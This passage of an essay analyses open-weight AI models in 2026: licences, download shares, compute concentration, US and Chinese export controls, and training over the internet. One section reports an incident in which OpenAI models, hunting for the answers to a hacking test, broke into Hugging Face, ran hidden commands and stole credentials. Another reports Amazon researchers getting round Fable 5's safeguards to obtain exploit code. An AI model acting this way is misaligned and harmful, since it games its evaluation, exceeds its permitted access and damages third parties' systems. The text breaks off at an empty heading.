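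In July 2026 Moonshot wrote a stricter licence for Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that a company offering models as a service must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Because affiliates count, a large cloud company can't avoid the rule by hosting Kimi through a small subsidiary.

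Hosting businesses are a more promising target than the companies that build products. They have to advertise which models they offer, so Moonshot can find them without intercepting anything, and they usually have lawyers and a reputation to protect. The rule might bring Moonshot a share of what large hosts earn from its work. It doesn't apply to a government that runs K3 for itself, because the government isn't selling models as a service.

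### The sale to SpaceX

Composer 2 first helped a smaller company compete with larger ones. Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both for the same programmers. The Decoder reports Cursor's estimate that a subscriber paying $200 a month for Anthropic's rival product could use about $5,000 worth of computing power. Cursor couldn't match that subsidy while paying full price for Anthropic's models. Composer 2 cost a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, and it gave Cursor, a start-up without the money to train a leading model from scratch, some independence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

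SpaceX, which owns the world's largest known AI data centre, then bought Cursor. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that in April SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor told its customers that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". It has since renamed its tool Grok Build, after SpaceX's models.

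Little of the $60 billion can be credited to Kimi. SpaceX said it valued Cursor's reach among expert software engineers, and Cursor had built that following with other companies' models. But Kimi let Cursor offer a competitive model of its own in the month before SpaceX secured its option, which may have raised the price.

Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, and Moonshot's licence doesn't require anyone to publish a modified model. Cursor's additional training accounts for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. That is nearly six times the compute used for the Kimi base, up from three times previously. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. When that model is ready, Cursor may no longer need Kimi.

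Developers of open-weight models can still do well commercially. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that in August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors at a valuation of $74 billion, which is more than SpaceX paid for Cursor. Such companies mostly earn money by running their own models for customers. aiproem, in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, explains that a model rereads the same files repeatedly during a coding session, and customers pay a discounted rate for the tokens it rereads. Most of the tokens customers pay for are discounted in this way, so list prices can make the Chinese companies look less profitable than they are.

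### Whose models people download

One company's fortunes are weak evidence about the market as a whole. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough measurement. It uses Hugging Face's internal logs of downloads for every week from June 2020 to August 2025, and several of the researchers work at the company.

They cleaned the data before counting:

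1. They counted each user at most once a day for each model, so that a program fetching the same file every minute would not inflate the total.
2. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.
3. For most comparisons they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Old software keeps fetching outdated models that nobody really uses.

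The table gives the resulting shares by where each model's developer is based. The last column covers only models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

| Developer's base | Whole period | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no stated organisation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
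| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

American companies lost the most download share. Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share was marginal by 2025. The change began with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which thousands of volunteers adapted to particular artistic styles. Their versions attracted downloads that would once have gone to large firms. The share of downloads going to companies of all kinds fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025.

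The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained the most of any individual firms and together accounted for about 14% of the latest year's downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration had fallen for several years but began to rise again in 2025 as these two gained share.

It was still low. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares:

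H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 1, and a market of ten equal firms scores 0.1. In the latest year, the ten most-downloaded developers had shares from 16.4% down to 2.2%, and the squares of those shares add up to about 0.05. The many smaller developers add at most another 0.01, so the total is roughly the score of a market with twenty equal firms.

### What downloads leave out

The list of top developers overstates how many independent sources of models there are. lmstudio-community, which ranks first with 16.4%, repackages other people's models so that they run well on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it received more than 22% of the latest year's downloads. Their work is useful, especially to people with a single gaming card, but they don't train the models they distribute. They would soon have far fewer new models to repackage if DeepSeek and Qwen stopped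 publishing.

Longpre and colleagues also traced each adapted model back to its base and credited it to the original developer. Developers outside the top twenty still held more than half the market, so repackaging alone does not explain why the market is so spread out.

Each download also counts the same, whoever makes it. A student who tries a model once adds one to the total, and so might a company that downloads it once, copies it to ten thousand chips and serves it to millions of customers. The total excludes copies made without a download, such as when an army copies weights from a contractor's disk. Download counts therefore measure how many people are interested in a model much better than how much it is used or by whom.

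The sizes of the downloaded models give a better hint about power. Between 2023 and 2025 the mean size rose about 25-fold, from 827 million weights to 20.8 billion. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which means that a minority of users moved to much larger models. Longpre and colleagues interpret this as growing inequality between users who can run models with many billions of weights and the majority who can't.

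Some of that gap may reflect what people need, since many useful tools for searching or sorting text are small. But the newly published models were even larger than the downloaded ones, and the researchers think users may take more than a year to catch up with what developers release.

Download counts also leave out closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If so, closed models earn nearly five times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. Even if the market for open models is evenly divided, it may be only a fifth of total usage.

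### Who owns the chips

Computing power is much harder to spread. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and Meta expects to open a site more than twice as large by January 2028. A site of about a gigawatt takes around two years to build. Very few organisations can pay for one, and the largest keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

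Chinese developers overtook American ones in downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, but China trails far behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 105,000 H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models, now better known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

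The best open-weight models lag less than this compute gap would suggest, and Epoch AI put them about four months behind in early 2026. A company with a tenth of the chips can evidently stay close, perhaps by training on stronger models' outputs or by hiring well, but it can't serve as many customers or run as many copies for itself.

The gap also depends on the test. In scores published by Cursor, Composer 2.5 roughly matched two leading closed models at fixing bugs in several programming languages, scoring 79.8% against 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. A buyer who needed only that skill would have seen little difference. On longer command-line tasks, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, level with Opus but 13 points behind GPT-5.5.

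### Who runs open models for others

Most people who use a very large open model do so through a host. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Willison found seven companies offering it on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. A customer refused by one company could try another, but having seven sellers didn't yet offer much protection against high prices. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those prices may reflect the cost of running such a large model, or the agreements that the new licence requires.

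OpenRouter also provides the most quoted figures on actual use. *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), by the investment firm Wing VC, says that OpenRouter handles more than 20 trillion tokens a week, and that Chinese models went from almost none of them to a majority within eighteen months. Its claim that China has "already won the open layer" goes further than these figures support. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users are few and unrepresentative and its totals favour models that people can't easily get elsewhere. For example, a programmer can get Claude directly from Anthropic, and that use isn't counted in OpenRouter's totals.

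The trend in business use probably points the same way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, who saw use of open-weight models surge in the spring because the flagship closed models were too expensive. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. An investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. These are opinions from people in the industry, some of whom stand to gain if they are right.

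People may not need a host for everyday questions. Tomasz Tunguz, another investor, reports on *Intelligence per watt*, in which Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that run on local machines, using over a million real requests. The local models matched a leading data-centre model on 89% of everyday chat and reasoning questions. Compression also helps by letting models fit in less memory. Longpre and colleagues found that compressed models, which store each weight in fewer bits, rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

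### A thirteenfold fall in price

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on a harder one.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If prices fall 13-fold, a roughly ninefold drop must come from something else, such as more efficient models, better software or thinner profit margins. People with old hardware benefit too, because a better open model makes the same gaming card more useful.

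But a lower price benefits every buyer. Suppose a residents' association has $100 a month for AI and an interior ministry has $10 million. After a 13-fold fall in price, the association can buy what would have cost $1,300 a year earlier, and the ministry can buy what would have cost $130 million. The ministry's budget is still 100,000 times the association's.

The price cut changes which jobs the association and the ministry can afford. A careful check of the town's accounts cost $1,300 last year and now costs $100, so the association can pay for it for the first time. The ministry may have wanted to read the messages of everyone in a large city, which would have cost $130 million a month. That now costs $10 million a month, so the ministry can start. The same price cut gave the association a useful check on the town council and reduced its members' privacy.

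An actor that already has everything it needs gains little when models become cheaper to use. A household with enough translation and homework help won't use 13 times as much. Surveillance, advertising and hacking have no such limit, because there is nearly always another message to read or another system to probe. Owners of large numbers of chips can therefore spend nearly all of the savings on more of this work, especially since it divides easily among many machines.

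### When Hugging Face needed a model of its own

The same open weights can free an organisation from dependence on a supplier when it matters. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder had uploaded a dataset that made the company's servers run hidden commands while processing it. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. An AI system carried out the whole attack in many thousands of small steps.

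When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not yet know that the models were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models had been searching for the answers to a hacking test and had found them in Hugging Face's database.

When safeguards stopped commercial models from analysing the attack log, the investigators switched to Z.ai's GLM 5.2. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Using GLM 5.2, the investigators sorted real damage from decoys in hours, which they said would usually take days.

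No host could have given it quite the same thing, because even a supplier willing to make an exception would have needed time to check who was asking and would have received a log containing stolen passwords. Z.ai received nothing, so it couldn't tell whether the person pasting in attack commands was defending a network or breaking into one, and it couldn't have stopped an attacker.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it passed its complaint on to the companies concerned. It advised others to choose and test a capable model before an emergency and have it ready on their own machines.

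Some can follow that advice more easily than others. Below the disclosure, a reader asked whether smaller organisations would be helpless without a server full of data-centre chips. Another reader replied that four "sparks", presumably NVIDIA's desktop AI computers, could run GLM 5.2 well enough for this kind of work. If that is right, a newspaper or charity with one good engineer could prepare in the same way, though few households would do so.

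## How governments gain a hold over developers and their next models

A government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can often wait for them to go out of date. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. If every developer stopped publishing weights and closed models kept improving, within a year that lag would grow to about sixteen months. The old models would still translate a letter as well as before, but they would be much less useful for defending a computer against a newer model. Whoever controls the next release therefore largely decides which models individuals will have in a year.

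Governments can gain control over developers and their next models through laws that forbid a release or require a licence for it. Export rules can keep a developer from getting the chips it needs for training, and public funding for a model can come with conditions. A state can also buy a developer or make it merge with others. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that China has consolidated its rail, nuclear, airline and telecoms industries and could do the same with its AI laboratories. Governments can also put pressure on staff, for instance by barring foreign researchers from the models they work on, as American officials did in June 2026.

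### What the US government ordered in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent the company a letter about both.

The order, in a letter seen by Bloomberg News (2026), required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the models. American export law counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company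 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, but it named only a type of risk and gave no evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the problem only verbally.

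The problem turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says that all of them could do it, though it had an obvious interest in that result. If Anthropic is right, the order removed a closed model from the market for a capability that other available models shared. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

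Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in two steps.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 June | No licence needed for organisations on a government list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

For a few days, the government chose which organisations could use a private company's strongest model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

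The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also never treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would grant the power that the letter assumed. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

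A licence requirement covering every foreign national would stop an open-weight developer from publishing at all, because the developer can't control who downloads a public file. The same requirement would achieve very little once the weights were out. The government's hold over an open-weight model is therefore strongest just before release, when only the developer has a copy.

### What the government gained from lifting the order

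The order covered two existing models, but the settlement also covered future ones. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on releases of current and future models. The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises.

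By its own account, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and staff to work beside government testers. The order didn't produce all of this, since some of it extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

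An executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary procedure in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies can still decline to take part, but they know the agency may then limit the distribution of their models.

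Kessler also said the June letter had not needed review by other departments. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he denied that the letter was based on a phone call. OpenAI received no such letter but felt similar pressure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

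### Possible curbs on Chinese models

In July the American debate turned to weights that people could already download. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that accounts had appeared around 20 July of the Trump administration reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The administration also considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

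According to a release from the House Homeland Security Committee, the head of the White House science office said on 22 July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. The US trade representative considered Chinese distillation a form of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that American models had no detailed safety standards yet.

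A ban would let the US government decide which models American companies may run, and it would make those companies more dependent on American suppliers. It couldn't delete copies of K3 that people had already downloaded, but most individuals need a host to use K3, and regulators can find hosts through their addresses and bank accounts. The ban would probably restrict ordinary American users more than it would restrict a foreign army or a criminal with their own machines. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research".

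Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Chan and another analyst considered it more workable to discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models.

### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

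The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, a few days after the reports of a ban. It argues that open weights create competition between model developers, and between the firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. It says this competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. On security, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Tom's Hardware counted 25 companies backing the letter at its launch, and Microsoft's copy lists more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August.

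The letter would leave the decision to publish with developers. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". It doesn't commit its signatories to publish anything, and Google, OpenAI and Meta signed it while keeping their strongest models closed. It describes concentration among companies that sell models, but Amazon and Microsoft also signed, and like Google they own vast data centres and would gain from a large supply of free models that need somewhere to run.

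Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but wouldn't address his main fear, that an authoritarian state could build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or repression at home. Such a state could do this without publishing its models. He proposed three other measures.

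The first policy is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling. China makes few such chips, so restricting them gives the US government some control over how large the next Chinese models can be. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a successful chip policy would also slow the supply of free models to people in every other country. Amodei counts slower training in China as a benefit because developers there are beyond the reach of American law. In November the Commerce Department extended these controls with a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely in foreign data centres.

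His second measure is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese models within a few months of American ones despite the shortage of chips. The crackdown would shift some control to closed developers, who would have more say over what others may learn from their models' answers. The industry letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique but accepts targeted legal action against unlawful extraction, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Distillation is hard to prove in practice, and supporters of open models told Axios that treating it as theft could end up restricting models made without it.

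The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Whoever wrote the tests and set the pass mark would decide which weights developers could release to the public.

The same test would be harder for an open model to pass. In June Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a better classifier, a separate program on its own servers that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. An open-weight developer could publish a classifier too, but anyone could run the model without it, so the model would have to pass the test without it. A rule that applied the same test to open and closed models would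 therefore stop open ones more often, which is fair in one sense, since published weights are harder to control.

### China's draft export rules

Many people outside China now depend on what Chinese companies choose to publish, and Beijing has begun to claim a role in those choices. In July, President Xi Jinping made much the same case for openness as the American letter (Fortune, 2026). But Outlook India reported that month that Beijing was also considering restricting overseas access to China's leading models.

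On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

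The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect copies of Kimi K3. New open-source exports would need only a simplified licence, but the ministry could presumably refuse one for a model it wanted to keep in the country.

The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Washington's June order, by contrast, treated remote access as an export. If the Chinese rules take effect in this form, a developer with a restricted model may find it easier to sell foreigners access than to give them the weights. Rules meant to prevent misuse could therefore push companies towards closed models, over which both they and the Chinese state keep more control.

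### The House committees' report

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecoms firms whose cheap products spread through American networks and cost billions of dollars to remove.

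The comparison is only partly right. The maker can't switch off or change a downloaded model, but the model might contain hidden flaws, which ordinary tests may miss, according to the report. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this part of the report vague, since any AI system could have hidden flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted and checks the model's files before using them.

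The report's argument about dependence is stronger. The report describes releasing open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence" and says China has begun to make money from it. A company that has built its products on Chinese models will want the next version too, and Beijing may be able to withhold it or set conditions. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argued in June that wide use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage even if the party takes no action. Uren cites OpenRouter figures showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests in August. OpenRouter's users are not typical of the market, though the committees point out that its figures also miss models that companies run privately.

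The chairmen made twelve recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private individuals could still download and use them. Controlling what the government and its suppliers buy could by itself change which models many companies choose.

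It may have done so already. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor was training a replacement for them with SpaceX anyway, so politics was probably not its only motive.

The report also proposes a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to the leading American models for training. This is the recommendation most helpful to individuals, because it would add a source of models instead of removing one. It might require closed developers to let others use their models for training, or pay them to allow it. But developers who train on public machines need the government's goodwill for their next model. A later administration could require them to keep certain weights private, or to serve the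 army first, in return for computing time.

### Developers that hold back their best models

Open releases may also become rarer for reasons other than government action. Meta has kept the weights of Muse Spark private, and Alderson wrote in June 2026 that Alibaba was increasingly releasing models first, and sometimes only, through its own API. The French company Mistral, like Moonshot, had attached conditions to commercial use, while DeepSeek moved toward greater openness.

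Alderson's explanation is that training is expensive, developers are for-profit companies, and a rival can sell access to a free model without having paid to train it. If open releases stopped, customers would lose the alternative that limits what closed developers can charge. Alderson compares open models to generic medicines and writes that companies hosting them generally charge less than a tenth of what the leading closed developers do.

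Events since June have partly gone against the prediction. Moonshot published K3 in July, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after a delay for safety tests. Developers seem to be choosing what to hold back and whom to charge rather than giving up open release altogether. But each company that stops releasing open weights makes the remaining ones more important. If most good open-weight models come from a handful of developers in one country, that country's government needs to influence only those companies.

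### Whom the rules restrain

Critics of testing and export rules fear that release will depend on the approval of officials and the largest companies. David Sacks calls this regulatory capture, and the June episode partly supports him. The government acted through private letters to one company, a practice that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised at the July hearing. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. If regulators adopt that scale, the largest companies will have written the standard that other developers must meet. A company with thousands of employees can also spare staff and chips for government testers more easily than a small one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects restrictions on access to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated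 actors.

Yet the company that lost its best product for 18 days in June was one of the most valuable AI developers in the world, while small developers kept theirs. The tests Amodei proposes would exempt start-ups and universities. Anthropic has also supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that requires independent tests of frontier models every six months and lets the state sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. Anthropic was asking for rules that would cost it money, although it can afford them more easily than most developers.

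The effect of such rules on small developers depends on the threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Suppose a rule covers every model at least as capable as one that costs $90 million in computing power to train today. Three years later, the same capability would cost about $3.3 million, so the rule would also cover smaller developers it wasn't meant for. A threshold that rises with the best models would avoid this, but it would be safe only if a capability became less dangerous as the best models improved. That may be true of hacking, once defenders have better tools, but not of designing a virus. A threshold based on the developer's size would exempt small companies however dangerous their models were.

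Procedure matters as much as the threshold. In June Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and its critics on open weights could accept most of that. A published rule with a right of appeal would let a small developer know beforehand what it may release. If officials used private letters instead, the developer would have to guess what they want, and a cautious company would publish less. So far the United States has mostly used letters and requests, so the critics' account fits what happened in 2026 better than Amodei's, which fits rules that nobody has yet passed at the national level.

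Even well-designed rules of this kind restrain developers but not the state. Early access lets American officials examine a leading model weeks before the public can use it. They need that time to find dangerous flaws, but an intelligence agency among the testers could also use it to learn how the model might help its own work. Preventing that would require a separate law on what agencies may do with the models they test.

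## Attempts to share training, compute and governance

Governments and companies can cut off the supply of new open-weight models because so few organisations can afford to train them. *A Third Path*, by the founder of Pluralis, a company that trains models on many people's machines, argues that open-source AI depends on rich companies giving large models away, and that outsiders have no part in developing the next one. Several groups have tried to remove that dependence by pooling chips over the internet or by training models with public money.

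### Training over the internet

Inside a data centre, thousands of chips train on different texts and combine their corrections to the weights after every step, over very fast cables. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights, trained over connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

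The remedy is to exchange corrections less often and to send much less each time:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps.
2. It works out how its weights have changed and sends only the largest changes, in rounded form.
3. It keeps a record of what it left out and adds this to the next round's changes.
4. Everyone averages the changes they receive and begins the next round from the same updated model.

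Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this method for what they describe as the largest run of its kind. Participants trained for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, between exchanges, and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. From every block of 4,096 values they sent 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This was 146 times less data than a full exchange, which would send every value at 32 bits, and about 4,400 times less than a full exchange after every step.

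The table compares their model with two earlier models trained over the internet and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The last column gives scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Who could take part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 32.7% |
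| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta alone | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B shows that a group of strangers can train a competent model over ordinary internet connections, though it is about three years behind the best models. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that he thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024.

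Prime Intellect has since run a different stage of training over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers, which the company used to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This stage suits slow connections because most of the machines only have to run the model. But INTELLECT-2 still depended on a large company's model, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

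In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released three months later, took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train (calculated as roughly 6 × weights × tokens). That is near the top of the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs, so it doesn't change the estimate much.

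Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and leading runs about fivefold, so the gap between them is shrinking roughly fourfold a year and would disappear in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because internet projects would have to find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, which is worth about $30 billion, could manage a leading run by late-2025 standards. Large networks are also less efficient. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 participants might need six times as much computing power as a single data centre for the same result.

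If training over the internet grew that far, it would mainly limit control over the next model. An official can write to one company, as Lutnick did to Anthropic, but would find it harder to stop participants in many countries. Epoch AI points out that this dispersal would also put such models beyond any rule that relies on monitoring large data centres.

Sharing the training would do little to stop powerful actors from gaining more than others from open models. Covenant AI published its model under the Apache licence, so an army can use it as freely as anyone. The largest companies can also use the training methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a large company across several of its own sites, but both need methods that reduce communication between machines.

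### Who could join, and who was in charge

Training Covenant-72B was nominally open to anyone, but each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips. About 17 participants contributed at any one time, and they were probably small data-centre operators or people renting from one. The finished model is easier to run than to train, but even in a four-bit format its weights take up 36 gigabytes, slightly more than the best gaming card's memory.

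A program scored each participant's changes by testing whether they improved the model, then chose whose work to use. On average, it used the work of 17 out of 24 participants. Any open run needs such a filter against careless or malicious participants, but whoever writes the scoring rules has power over the other participants.

Covenant AI recruited and paid participants through Bittensor, a network that rewards people for AI work with newly issued digital tokens. It left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, weeks after publishing its paper. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that nobody was supposed to control. Three people jointly approve upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also said Steeves had stopped the flow of new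 tokens to Covenant AI's projects and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value within two hours.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he can't suspend payments and had no more privileges than any other token holder. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects, he said, because the projects weren't running, and this changed their payments as any sale does. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the three approvers.

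Even if Steeves is right on every point, his account shows how a rich actor could capture such a network. Payments depend on the buying and selling of tokens, so a large holder can reduce a project's income by selling, without breaking any rule. A ministry or a competitor could buy enough tokens to do the same. Nobody has reported such an attempt. The dispute with Steeves was internal, but it drove out Covenant AI, the network's best-known AI project. The project's finished weights were already public, so it lost only its existing way of paying for the next model.

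### Models that nobody holds whole

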